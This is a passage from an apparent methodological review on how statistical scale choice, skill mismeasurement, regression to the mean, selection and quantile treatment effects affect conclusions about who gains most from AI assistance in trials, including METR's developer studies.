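AI helps novices most by the two ratios, but not by the other two measures. With 40 people per cell, none of the differences is statistically significant. Even for the ratio of success rates, where the contrast looks greatest, the novices' ratio could plausibly be from 0.7 to 6.5 times the experienced group's.

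The four measures can differ on which group gained more because the groups started from different success rates. Adding 20 points to a 10% success rate triples it, while adding 20 points to a 50% rate multiplies it by only 1.4. Whenever experience and AI both affect the success rate, the effect of AI cannot be the same for both groups as a difference and as a ratio. An interaction will therefore exist on at least one of these scales, so finding one is unsurprising. If both groups had the same success rate without AI, all four measures would show the same group gaining more.

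### What a score shows about capability

Researchers often want to draw a conclusion about something behind the score, such as how capable people are at a task with whatever help they have. The classic warning about this comes from Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, which deals with memory experiments. Suppose people's recall falls more between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in another. A researcher might conclude that they forget faster in that condition. Loftus argued that this does not follow, and the same reasoning applies to AI trials:

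1. The trial measures a score, but the claim is about capability.
2. Usually, all anyone knows about the link between them is that greater capability produces a higher score. The exact curve is unknown.
3. Any such curve preserves order. If AI raises a group's score, it also raises the group's capability.
4. The curve need not preserve the size of differences. A rise from 2 to 5 on a rubric may represent more capability than a rise from 6 to 8, the same amount, or less.

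The next table shows three ways of converting rubric scores into capability. All of them keep the scores in order.

| | Score | Conversion A | Conversion B | Conversion C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices without AI | 2 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Novices with AI | 5 | 50 | 20 | 15 |
| Experts without AI | 6 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Experts with AI | 8 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Novices' gain | 3 | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Experts' gain | 2 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

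Novices gain more under conversion A, novices and experts gain equally under B, and experts gain more under C. We cannot tell from the scores alone which conversion is right.

Knowing the general shape of the curve helps in some cases. Suppose each further increase in capability adds less to the score. Loftus showed that if the gap in scores between two groups widens or stays the same as scores rise, the gap in capability must widen too. Only a narrowing gap is ambiguous, and most AI trials report a narrowing gap. If the curve bends the other way, a narrowing gap in scores means the gap in capability is narrowing too, and a widening one is ambiguous. An S-shaped curve, which is common for tests with a floor and a ceiling, bends both ways, so knowing its general shape doesn't help.

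### Removable differences and crossovers

An interaction is removable if some order-preserving change of the outcome scale makes it disappear. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) added a borderline category to Loftus's classification. The table gives an example of each type, using average scores out of 100.

| Pattern | Novices, without and with AI | Experts, without and with AI | Type |
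|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain, novices more | 20 → 50 | 60 → 70 | Removable |
| Novices gain, experts lose | 20 → 50 | 60 → 55 | Non-removable |
| Novices overtake experts | 20 → 70 | 50 → 60 | Non-removable |
| Experts gain nothing | 20 → 50 | 60 → 60 | Borderline |
| Novices exactly catch up | 20 → 60 | 50 → 60 | Borderline |

In the first row, stretching the top of the scale enough makes the experts' gain as large as the novices'. No stretching can do this in the third row, because the novices' rise from 20 to 70 includes the experts' rise from 50 to 60. Loftus counted both the second and third rows as crossovers, because rescaling can't remove the difference in either. Gail and Simon's definition of a crossover interaction includes only the second row, where the effect of AI changes sign.

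*Buy three but get only two* (2014) gives a related rule for designs with two groups and two arms. These designs have three effects (the average gain from AI, the average gap between the groups, and the interaction), and the smallest is always uninterpretable. A change of scale can remove the interaction unless the difference in gains is more than twice the average gain, in which case one group does worse with AI, or more than twice the average gap, in which case the group that is ahead without AI is behind with it.

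In the borderline patterns, a change of scale can remove the interaction unless an effect or a gap is exactly zero. The claim that AI helps novices and does nothing for experts describes one of these patterns, so it needs evidence that the experts' gain is zero. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn that a condition that is too easy or too hard can produce the novice-only pattern.

A change of scale could remove even the significant interaction in the Argentine trial by Cruces and colleagues. With the less educated control group's score set at zero, AI raised the less educated participants to 1.242 SD and the more educated ones from 0.548 to about 1.38 SD. The two groups gained equally in capability only if the 0.14 SD gap that remained with AI represents as much capability as the 0.548 SD gap without it. Each point near the top would then have to represent about four times as much capability as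 a point near the bottom. That could happen if the scoring compressed good answers, but the compression would have to be large. Calculating the distortion required is more useful than saying only that the interaction can be removed.

These definitions apply to changes in the scale of the averages. Transforming each person's score before averaging can change which group has the higher average. Two people who both score 5 have a lower average than two who score 1 and 10 (5 against 5.5), but a higher average if researchers first take the square root of each score (2.24 against 2.08). A crossover between averages can therefore appear or disappear if the groups' scores are spread differently. Success rates avoid this problem because each person either succeeds or fails.

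Chance can also produce a crossover in the data. Dunn and Anderson (2024), in *The monotonic linear model*, introduced a statistical procedure to judge whether, and to what extent, an interaction is removable. It starts from a model in which two factors have additive effects on an underlying quantity, and an unknown increasing curve converts that quantity into the score. If the data depart from this model by more than chance would explain, that is evidence of a non-removable interaction. With two groups and two arms, the procedure tests whether a crossover is larger than chance would explain. Dunn and Anderson think Loftus's ideas were adopted slowly largely because there was no such procedure earlier.

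Wagenmakers and colleagues found little awareness of the problem. They described three hypothetical experiments to 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, and asked whether they agreed with a conclusion about an underlying mental process. Only four recognised the removable interaction as such. In a supplement to the article, about half of the 268 written explanations relied on the plotted values and the interaction's statistical significance. None of the 14 introductory statistics textbooks they checked mentioned removable interactions. They also classified 66 significant interactions from the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and found 20 removable, 42 borderline and only four non-removable, although they had to classify almost half by eye.

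The survey and the journal are both from psychology, so they don't show how often people who run AI trials make the same mistake, though AI trials use the same kinds of outcome.

### Ceilings, test scores and time

A scale with a maximum score can create a difference between groups that benefit equally. Suppose AI improves everyone's work by the equivalent of 3 points on a rubric that stops at 10. Novices rise from 4 to 7. Experts should rise from 8 to 11, but graders can give them only 10, so their measured gain is 2. Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, show that ceilings and rating scales can both create interactions in this way. The problem is worse when the groups' starting scores are further apart, because one group is then closer to the limit. Rohrer and Arslan recommend models that treat a top score as "at least this high", or that use only the order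 of the ratings. The first kind recovers the missing differences only if it correctly assumes how scores would be distributed above the ceiling.

A rubric can also have a ceiling below its official maximum. If graders almost never give a 9 or a 10, scores for good work bunch at 8. A histogram of scores in each of the four cells may show this bunching, which an average over all participants can hide.

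Percent correct depends on which questions the test contains. Suppose a test has one question at each of difficulty levels 1 to 8, 10 and 12, and people answer every question up to their own level. AI raises a novice from level 3 to level 6 and an expert from level 8 to level 11. The novice answers three more questions correctly and the expert only one, although both moved up three levels. Adding questions at levels 9 to 11 could make the gains equal or reverse their order.

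Time has a meaningful zero and no upper limit, but researchers can express it in several ways. Suppose AI halves the time everyone needs for a task.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 120 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Time with AI | 60 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Minutes saved | 60 | 15 |
| Proportion saved | 50% | 50% |
| Extra tasks per hour | 0.5 | 2 |

If assistance cuts novices' and experts' times by the same proportion, novices, who start slower, save more minutes, while experts complete more extra tasks per hour. Analysing the logarithm of time compares the proportional savings, because halving any time changes its logarithm by the same amount. Wagenmakers and colleagues give the example of a 100 km journey, on which speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14.

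Dividing gains by a standard deviation (SD) also changes the scale. If novices and experts both gain 10 points, but novices' scores have an SD of 10 and experts' scores have an SD of 5, then novices gain 1 SD and experts gain 2 SD. Using the same SD for both groups avoids this difference.

### False interactions from the wrong model

Choosing a statistical model also means assuming a scale. In *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022) measured how often the wrong assumption produces an interaction. For each setting, they simulated 10,000 data sets, with samples of 250 to 1,000, in which two characteristics affected an outcome without interacting on the model's underlying scale. They then analysed the data with ordinary linear regression.

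For outcomes of success or failure, they generated the data from a logistic model, in which the two characteristics have additive effects on the log odds. When about half of people succeeded, linear regression produced close to the intended 5% of false positives. When over 75% succeeded and both characteristics had strong effects, it produced too many false positives at every sample size. In one setting, an average person had an 88% chance of success, and one more SD of either characteristic multiplied the odds by 2.7. A rough calculation suggests that linear regression would produce a false interaction in that setting in about 60% of samples of 250 people and nearly all samples of 1,000. Logistic regression kept the false positive rate at 5%. Because the logistic curve is symmetrical, success rates below 25% would cause the same problem for linear regression.

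The estimate itself is wrong, so adjusting the standard errors doesn't help, and a larger sample makes the problem worse by making the wrong estimate more precise. Domingue and colleagues found similar problems with counts, outcomes with a floor, and scales that stretch at one end. Models designed for counts and floors solved the first two problems, but stretched scales had no general solution because researchers rarely know how a scale is stretched.

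These interactions are false only as claims about the scale that generated the data. Suppose AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by four, so that novices improve from 50% to 80% and experienced people from 90% to 97%. A test comparing the two gains in percentage points would find a significant difference about half the time in a trial of 160 people, and 88% of the time in a trial of 400. Readers would be right to conclude that AI adds more successes per 100 novices than per 100 experienced people, but wrong to conclude that it multiplies novices' odds by more.

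### Two published claims on other scales

In the consulting experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, scores rose by 43% for the bottom half of consultants and 17% for the top half, each relative to that half's own starting score. The same gain in points is a larger percentage of a lower score, so percentages exaggerate the contrast. If the bottom half had started at 3.5 and the top half at 5, for example, they would have gained about 1.5 and 0.85 points. The bottom half's gain would then be 1.8 times the top half's, rather than 2.5 times. The gains in points would be equal only if the top half had started with about 2.5 times the bottom half's score, which is unlikely among such highly selected consultants. The bottom half therefore probably gained more in points too, but the claim still lacks a comparison with consultants who did not have AI.

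Percentages are a poor choice for this outcome because the rubric ran from 1 to 10 and had no meaningful zero. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports that GPT-4 plus training raised the average quality score by 1.48 points from 4.375, or 33.9%. If the graders had numbered the same scale from 0 to 9, the same gain would have been 44%. When GPT-4 replaced the human graders, the gain was a similar 1.35 points but only 19%, because GPT-4 gave the control group a much higher average of 7.098.

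The photograph experiment by Caplin and colleagues supports a more robust claim. The table gives approximate results, based on their estimates, for people one SD below and one SD above average ability.

| | One SD below | One SD above |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 61.5% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy with AI | 70.0% | 74.8% |
| Difference | 8.5 points | 5.3 points |
| Ratio of accuracy | 1.14 | 1.08 |
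| Odds ratio | 1.46 | 1.30 |
| Share of errors prevented | 22% | 17% |

The less able group gained more on all four scales. Another scale could in principle remove the interaction, but none of the usual ones does, partly because the two groups started only 8 points apart. Researchers who want a result that doesn't depend on their choice of scale can check whether the usual scales agree in this way.

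### Scales that matter in themselves

Loftus assumed that experimental results are interesting only for what they show about an underlying theory. That is reasonable for a memory researcher, but employers and regulators often care about the outcome itself. An employer with 100 AI licences may want to know how many more tasks its staff will complete, whatever the increase implies about their capability.

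The number of extra successes depends on the difference in success rates:

Extra successes = number of people given AI × (success rate with AI − success rate without AI)

In the invented trial, giving AI to 100 people would produce 20 extra successes whether they were novices or experienced. The novices' ratio of 3.0 is therefore no reason to favour them when allocating licences. VanderWeele and Knol's tutorial makes this argument for using the additive scale in public health, where an agency has to decide which group should get a treatment that is in short supply.

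Rohrer and Arslan show how much the choice of scale can matter with a simulated mentoring programme for 10,000 employees. Mentoring reduced the quit rate from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The relative reduction was larger for remote workers (76% versus 30%), as was the effect on the log odds. But giving 100 places to on-site workers would prevent about 14 resignations, compared with about 3 if the places went to remote workers. A company that wanted to keep as many staff as possible should therefore give the places to on-site workers.

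A removable interaction can therefore be a sound basis for a decision, because changing the scale doesn't alter the number of people who quit. A change in conditions would alter it, and Rohrer and Arslan add that the company might choose differently if on-site workers' high quitting rate was temporary. The differences in percentage points would then no longer apply, and the company would have to assume that some other measure of the effect stayed the same.

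This problem is severe in misuse trials because the trial task is usually easier than what a malicious person would have to do. Suppose AI raises novices' success from 10% to 30% on a trial task, and 1% of novices would succeed at the real task without AI. The forecast for novices with AI is 21% if the 20-point difference carries over to the real task, but 3% if the threefold ratio does.

| Measure assumed to stay the same | Forecast success rate with AI |
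|---|---|
| Difference of 20 points | 21% |
| Ratio of 3.0 | 3% |
| Odds ratio of 3.9 | About 4% |

One trial on one task cannot show which forecast is right. Researchers could test this by measuring uplift on several tasks of different difficulty and seeing which measure varies least across them.

The most suitable scale therefore depends on the question.

| Question | Suitable scale |
|---|---|
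| How many more people in this group would succeed with AI? | Difference in success rates |
| By what factor would AI multiply this group's successes? | Ratio of success rates |
| How many working hours would AI save? | Difference in time |
| By what proportion would AI cut the time per task? | Ratio of times, or difference in log time |
| What would happen at a different starting rate? | Whichever measure stays stable across tasks or groups |
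| Does AI increase novices' capability more? | A measurement model, unless there is a crossover |

If several questions matter, Rohrer and Arslan recommend reporting the results on each relevant scale. When a trial's outcome is success or failure, publishing the counts for all four cells lets readers calculate any of these measures.

### What item response models add

An item response model tries to measure capability directly by using the pattern of answers to individual questions. In the simplest version, the probability that a person with capability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly is

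P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A person whose capability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The model estimates each question's difficulty along with people's capability, so it can account for a test that has many easy questions and few hard ones. A given gain in success rate also counts as larger near 0% or 100% than near 50%. If all the questions were equally difficult and everyone in a group had the same capability, the gain in θ would be the log odds ratio. Success rates like those in the invented trial would then give gains of 1.35 for novices and 0.85 for experienced people.

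The choice of scale can change a conclusion about a gap between groups. Rohrer and Arslan cite von Hippel and Hamrock (2019), who studied whether test-score gaps between advantaged and disadvantaged pupils grow fastest over the summer. The answer depended on whether they used the estimated number of correct answers or an item response score.

The model's extra information comes from assuming that the logistic curve describes how capability affects answers and, in this version, that one capability underlies all of them. Even a good fit doesn't prove that the units are equal, because researchers could stretch the θ scale, change the curve to match, and predict exactly the same answers. Domingue and colleagues warn that neither raw totals nor item response scores necessarily have equal intervals.

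Another assumption, that each question is equally difficult in both arms for people with the same θ, is especially likely to fail in AI trials. Suppose AI answers factual questions almost perfectly but gives little help with questions of judgement. Factual questions would be much easier in the AI arm, but judgement questions would be about as hard in both, so a single set of difficulties could not describe both arms. The estimated gains of novices and experts would then depend on how many questions of each kind the test contained. Researchers can check the assumption by estimating the difficulties separately in each arm, but with a few dozen people per arm, the estimates would be so imprecise that they would reveal only the largest differences.

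## Errors in sorting participants by skill

Even on a sensible scale, researchers can draw the wrong conclusion about who gains from AI if they misjudge participants' skill. They usually judge it from a short test or a questionnaire, and errors in these measures can make AI seem to help weaker people most when it helps everyone equally, or can hide a real difference.

### Regression to the mean

A test score depends partly on ability and partly on luck, such as which questions came up. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people. At a reliability of 0.6, the other 40% is noise. Many people in the bottom half are there partly through bad luck, which they are unlikely to have again, so as a group they score closer to the average on a retest:

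Expected retest score = reliability × first score

If scores follow a bell curve, the bottom half averages 0.80 standard deviations (SD) below the average on the first test and about 0.48 SD below it on the retest. The bottom half therefore appears to gain 0.32 SD without AI, and the top half appears to lose the same amount.

Now suppose that AI raises everyone's second score by 0.5 SD.

| | Bottom half | Top half |
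|---|---|---|
| First test, both arms | −0.80 | 0.80 |
| Second test, control arm | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| Second test, AI arm | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Before-and-after gain in the AI arm | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Difference between the arms on the second test | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Someone who looked only at the AI arm would report that weaker participants gained more than four times as much as stronger ones. Comparing the AI and control arms within each half gives the right answer, because control participants regress to the mean by the same amount.

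Scores converge even more when the second task requires different skills from the first. That is why, in the consulting experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, a one-point gap on the assessment task corresponded to a gap of only 0.17 points on the main task.

Trials in which everyone works both with and without AI also have this problem if researchers use the same unaided score to rank people and to calculate their gains. An unlucky unaided session lowers a person's rank and inflates her gain. Caplin and colleagues avoided this by using one set of photographs to rank people and another to calculate their gains.

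### How noise hides a real difference

Comparing the arms within each group removes the false gain, but some people are still in the wrong group. If the skill measure has a reliability of 0.6, a median split puts about 22% of people in the wrong half for their true ability.

Suppose AI adds 30 points for people whose true ability is below the median and 10 points for everyone else. The measured bottom half then gains 0.78 × 30 + 0.22 × 10, or about 26 points, and the measured top half gains about 14, so the measured difference is about 11 points instead of the true 20. Detecting it takes roughly three times as many people as it would with a perfect test, and splitting a score in two raises the number further. If the gain changes steadily with ability instead of jumping at the median, noise matters less, and the trial needs about 1.7 times as many people.

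Researchers who know the test's reliability can correct the estimate, in this example by dividing it by 0.56. But the standard error increases by the same factor, so the corrected estimate is no easier to distinguish from zero. Using a better test reduces the number of people needed. For example, averaging two tests of the same quality raises the reliability from 0.6 to 0.75, which reduces that number by more than a quarter.

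### Groups based on predicted performance

Many trials have no skill test and record only facts such as age, education and job history. Researchers may then use these facts to predict how each participant would have scored without AI. They fit a model to the control arm's scores, apply it to everyone in both arms, and compare the arms among people with low, medium and high predicted scores.

Abadie, Chingos and West (2018), in *Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments*, named this procedure endogenous stratification and showed that it can be badly biased. David McKenzie explains the problem in a World Bank blog post, *Endogenous stratification*. The bias comes from overfitting. The model fits the luck in the control arm's scores as well as any real pattern. If a control participant has a bad day, the model's prediction falls for him and for people like him, so the low-prediction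 group contains too many unlucky control participants. The model wasn't fitted to the AI arm's scores, so luck in those scores doesn't affect which group an AI-arm participant is in.

As a result, the comparison overstates the effect of AI among people predicted to perform poorly and understates it among people predicted to perform well. Most AI trials report this same pattern, so such an analysis could seem to confirm the earlier findings even if AI helped everyone equally.

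The next table gives approximate sizes for the false difference when AI helps everyone equally, the researchers split people at the median prediction, and the characteristics in the model have no real connection with performance.

| People in the control arm | Characteristics in the model | False difference between the halves |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 | 0.38 SD |
| 80 | 10 | 0.55 SD |
| 500 | 5 | 0.15 SD |
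| 500 | 10 | 0.22 SD |

The false difference is largest when the characteristics used to predict scores have no predictive value. If five characteristics really explained a fifth of the variation in scores, the false difference with 80 controls would fall from 0.38 to about 0.16 SD. Still, McKenzie notes that Abadie and colleagues found the bias could be substantial in samples of around 1,000, which is larger than most uplift trials.

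Abadie and colleagues proposed two remedies:

- **Leave-one-out estimation.** The researchers predict each control participant's score from a model fitted to all the other control participants, so nobody's luck affects his own prediction. For the AI arm, they use a model fitted to the whole control arm.
- **Repeated split-sample estimation.** The researchers randomly divide the control arm in two, fit the model on one part, and compare the AI arm only with the other part. They repeat this with many different divisions and average the results.

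Both methods greatly reduce the bias, and the split-sample method performed best in the simulations. Neither makes the predictions more accurate, so weak predictors will still put many people in the wrong group. Researchers with data from a pilot or an earlier trial can fit the model on that data instead, which avoids the overfitting bias because the model is fitted without data from the new trial.

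### Groups formed after assignment

Comparing the arms within groups works only if people would have been in the same group whichever arm they joined. Grouping them by a characteristic measured before randomisation ensures this. Some later characteristics exist in only one arm.

The amount that people use AI is the most tempting example. Suppose AI has no effect and 40% of people succeed in each arm. Half the participants in each arm are keen and succeed 60% of the time with or without AI, while the other half succeed 20% of the time. In the AI arm, the keen half use AI heavily and the rest use it little. Comparing each half with the whole control arm makes heavy use appear to add 20 points and light use appear to subtract 20. The control arm has keen people too, but researchers can't identify them by their use of a system they didn't have.

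The bias can also go the other way if people who are stuck ask the AI more questions. An analysis of usage in the AI arm, such as Hong and colleagues' for the Active Site trial, therefore can't show whether heavier use helps.

Sorting participants by how they use AI raises the same problem. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly assigned undergraduates to study a topic and write an essay with or without AI. Students with AI scored higher on unaided tests, both immediately and, by a smaller margin, a week later. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. To conclude that tutoring causes more lasting learning, we would need to know that students were randomly assigned to these uses. If they chose for themselves, those who asked for explanations may have been more interested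 in the topic, which could also explain why their gains lasted.

*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review, describes a similar finding among software developers. Developers who asked conceptual questions or requested explanations learned more afterwards, but the review points out that the researchers observed these habits rather than randomising them.

Experimenters can avoid the problem by assigning the type of assistance. In a high school field experiment described in the same review, an AI tutor that gave hints instead of solutions largely prevented the learning losses that occurred with an unrestricted chatbot. Such an experiment can show how a different tool affects a whole class, but not which pupils would have chosen to use it well.

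### The study of "AI Interaction Competence"

Anand and Idan (2026) claim in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* that the gain from AI depends on what they call AI Interaction Competence (AIC), the ability to prompt a model well and to filter and check its output. In their experiment, 179 participants at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, spent three days studying how large language models work. One arm could use only the free version of ChatGPT. The other could use textbooks, videos, other people and anything else except language models.

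The ChatGPT arm averaged 56% on the final exam and the control arm 48%. The interaction between ChatGPT access and AIC was positive and statistically significant (p < 0.05), but the paper doesn't report its size. The interactions of ChatGPT access with students' grades (p = 0.59) and pre-trial exam scores (p = 0.2) were not significant.

The paper contradicts itself about when the researchers measured AIC and in whom, which we need to know to judge this result. According to the methods section, all participants rated their own AIC in a survey before randomisation. According to the results section, participants were not asked to rate it, and the researchers inferred it from "behavioral performance". A later passage refers to participants who demonstrated high AIC "at baseline".

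If participants rated their own AIC before randomisation, the groups are legitimate, but the finding would be that people who considered themselves good with chatbots gained more, which is weaker than a finding about demonstrated skill. If the researchers judged AIC from behaviour during the three days, they could not have measured it properly in the control arm, which was barred from using language models. They might also have classed people as competent because those people had learned a lot. A self-rating seems more likely, because the interaction test needs AIC scores from both arms and the paper describes no behavioural test before randomisation.

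Dropout is a problem under either reading. Twenty people left the control arm before the final exam, compared with nine in the ChatGPT arm, and the analysis includes only those who stayed. Because people dropped out after assignment, the arm they were in could have affected who stayed. Anand and Idan think that being denied language models discouraged people from continuing, and they found that those who preferred to learn with such models tended to have higher AIC. People with high AIC may therefore have been the most likely to leave the control arm. The benefit of ChatGPT for people with high AIC would look too large if the more able of them left, and too small if the less able did.

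The paper also contains a likely example of regression to the mean. In the control arm, people with low scores on the first exam improved most. Anand and Idan attribute this to low scorers having more room to improve, but noise in a 15-question exam would produce the same pattern. They classed anyone with eight or more correct answers as advanced. If the questions were equally hard, someone who would average seven correct over many such exams would reach eight about 40% of the time. The pattern was weaker in the ChatGPT arm. That difference could be due to chance, since the formal interaction was not significant, but regression to the mean doesn't explain it because it affects both arms.

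### When experience stands in for something else

Because trials don't randomise experience, even a perfect measure of it would leave the question of why one group gained more.

Suppose AI adds 30 points for people who are used to chatbots and 10 points for people who are not, whatever their experience in the subject. If 80% of novices and 30% of experienced people are used to chatbots, novices gain 26 points on average and experienced people gain 16. A large enough trial would correctly find that novices gain 10 points more. Experience is a real effect modifier here, but it doesn't cause the difference in gains. If an employer taught everyone to use chatbots, both groups would gain 30 points.

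To separate the two explanations, researchers can measure familiarity before the trial and let the effect of AI depend on both characteristics:

Score = β₀ + β₁ × Experience + β₂ × Familiarity + β₃ × AI + β₄ × (AI × Experience) + β₅ × (AI × Familiarity) + error

In the example, β₅ would be 20 points and β₄ would be zero. If the model left out the last interaction and adjusted only for familiar people scoring higher or lower in general, β₄ would still pick up the extra gain that comes from familiarity. Experience and familiarity overlap in this example, so with the interaction included, the trial needs about a third more people to estimate β₄ as precisely as it could if the two were unrelated.

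Measurement error also limits the adjustment. Anand and Idan report a correlation of 0.46 between AIC and performance on the first exam. If people with more knowledge gained more from ChatGPT, some of that extra gain would show up as an effect of AIC, even in a model that included the exam score, because a short exam measures knowledge imperfectly.

### METR's trials with software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 developers completed 246 real tasks on software projects where they had worked for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, rather than for each developer. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed afterwards that it had saved them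 20% of the time. Several subgroup explanations for this surprising average effect are tempting.

One explanation is that AI slows down experts. Becker and colleagues found some support for this, since the slowdown was greater on tasks that developers knew more about. But the trial didn't randomise familiarity, and familiar tasks may differ from unfamiliar ones in other ways. It also had no inexperienced developers, so it can't show whether they would have gained. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising too far, and think AI could substantially speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

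Another explanation is that the developers hadn't learned to use the tools. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, which seven of the 16 developers (44%) had used before. The slowdown was similar for those seven, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. But with groups of seven and nine, this is weak evidence that practice makes no difference. If the tasks were equally noisy, the 95% interval for the ratio between the two groups' effects would extend from about 27% below the estimate to 37% above it.

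The result for the developer with the most tool experience doesn't settle the question either. Each developer completed only about 15 tasks, so an individual's result is about four times as uncertain as the overall one. Even if AI slowed every developer by exactly 19%, each would have a nearly 30% chance of appearing faster with it, and we would expect four or five of the 16 to do so. If the most experienced developer appeared faster, that could easily be luck. The benefit may also have caused the experience, because people who benefit from a tool may keep using it. Becker and colleagues call their analysis of such factors speculative and note that they lacked the statistical power for multiple comparisons within subsets.

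METR (2026) followed this with a larger experiment, which began in August 2025 and used newer AI tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks.

| | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
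| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The returning developers appear to have gained more than the new ones, perhaps because of their earlier practice. But the difference could easily be due to chance, since the published intervals imply a p-value of about 0.3.

Selection makes even the averages hard to interpret. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. This had also happened to some extent in the first trial. One participant's LessWrong post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, describes not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing unaided.

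Randomisation can't correct for this, because it balances only the tasks that developers submit. The comparison may be fair for those tasks but leave out the ones where AI helps most. If returning and new developers held back different kinds of task, that choice could account for the entire difference between their gains. Selection also continued after assignment, because some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which AI was forbidden, and one finished none of them.

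METR believes AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026, but calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the change. It is considering several new designs. One would give developers a fixed task, so they couldn't hold back the tasks they most want to do with AI. This would not bring back developers who refuse to work without AI, but shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade some of them to take part.

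## Effects on the upper tail of performance

Comparing groups by skill requires measuring each participant's skill, and such measures are often poor or missing. Without one, researchers can still compare the full range of outcomes in the two arms, including the best results with AI and the best results without it. People who study misuse care about the best results because one very capable user might be enough to cause serious harm. But a small trial has few top performers, and a gap between the arms' top scores doesn't show that AI helped the most able people.

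### Comparing the arms at the same rank

The quantile treatment effect (QTE) is the difference between the arms' outcomes at the same rank. For a rank τ between 0 and 1,

QTE(τ) = Q₁(τ) − Q₀(τ)

A share τ of the AI arm scores at or below Q₁(τ), and Q₀(τ) is the same cutoff for the control arm. At τ = 0.5, the quantile treatment effect (QTE) is the difference between the two medians. At τ = 0.95, it is the difference between the scores that cut off the top 5% of each arm.

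The simplest way to estimate a QTE is to sort the scores in each arm, find the score at the chosen rank, and subtract. Quantile regression, which Koenker and Bassett introduced in 1978, finds the same score by minimisation. It looks for the value q that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ wᵢ × |Yᵢ − q|

The weight wᵢ is τ for scores above q and 1 − τ for scores below it. At τ = 0.9, a score above q counts nine times as much as an equally distant score below it, so the best q has about a tenth of the scores above it. Writing the problem this way lets researchers add other variables, as in ordinary regression.

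By chance, one arm may contain more experienced people than the other. *Efficient Semiparametric Estimation of Quantile Treatment Effects* (Firpo, 2007) proposed a two-step method that can correct for this. Researchers first estimate each person's probability of being in the AI arm from their baseline characteristics. They then estimate the quantiles separately in each arm, giving more weight to people whose characteristics are under-represented there.

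### Equal QTEs from very different gains

Suppose four people would score 1, 2, 3 and 4 without AI, and the group's scores with AI would be 2, 3, 4 and 5. The QTE is 1 at every rank. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Person | Without AI | With AI, first possibility | With AI, second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 |

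In the first possibility, everyone gains 1. In the second, the weakest person gains 4 and nobody else changes. The trial's data would be the same either way, as in the earlier example with success rates.

*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) points out that a difference in quantiles is not the same as a quantile of the differences. In the second possibility, the QTE at the median is 1 but the median person gains nothing. QTEs also tend to understate how much gains vary. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* (2022) notes that the average squared QTE can't exceed the average squared individual gain. Here the average squared QTE is 1, and the average squared individual gain is 4 if only person A gained.

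Even without further assumptions, a positive QTE at any rank means that AI helped somebody, and a negative QTE at any rank means that it harmed somebody. If AI had harmed nobody, no rank could have a lower score with AI than without it.

### Rank invariance

To interpret the QTE at the 95th percentile as the gain of the person at that percentile, researchers must assume rank invariance. This means that each person would hold the same rank with AI as without it. Only the first possibility in the table satisfies this assumption, because in the second the weakest person moves to the top.

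*Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference* (Fan and Park, 2009) shows that, even under rank invariance, quantile treatment effects (QTEs) match the quantiles of individual gains only if the QTEs also increase with rank. Suppose AI adds 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to the scores of four people, ordered from weakest to strongest, and their ranks stay the same. The QTE at the top is then 1, which is the top performer's gain but also the smallest gain in the group.

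Rank invariance is doubtful in AI trials because people differ in how well they spot an AI's errors, and because AI can replace one skill but not another. In the earlier example of two workers with opposite strengths, a drafting AI raised the weaker worker's output from 2 to 4 and left the stronger worker's at 3. The QTE is 1 at both ranks, although one worker gained 2 and the other gained nothing. Luck also changes ranks. *On Quantile Treatment Effects, Rank Similarity, and Variation of Instrumental Variables* (2025) considers cases in which ranks are noisier under one condition, such as when a new treatment has unexpected side effects. An unfamiliar AI system might also make ranks noisier.

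Researchers can partly test rank invariance with baseline characteristics. If everyone keeps the same rank, the top quarter of the AI arm should resemble the top quarter of the control arm in experience, education and everything else measured at the start, apart from chance differences. A clear difference is evidence against rank invariance, but similarity doesn't prove it, since people with the same characteristics may have swapped places. The test is also weak in small trials. With 75 people per arm, each top quarter has about 19 people, so the share with a given characteristic would have to differ by about 45 percentage points for the test to have 80% power.

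### What the data show without that assumption

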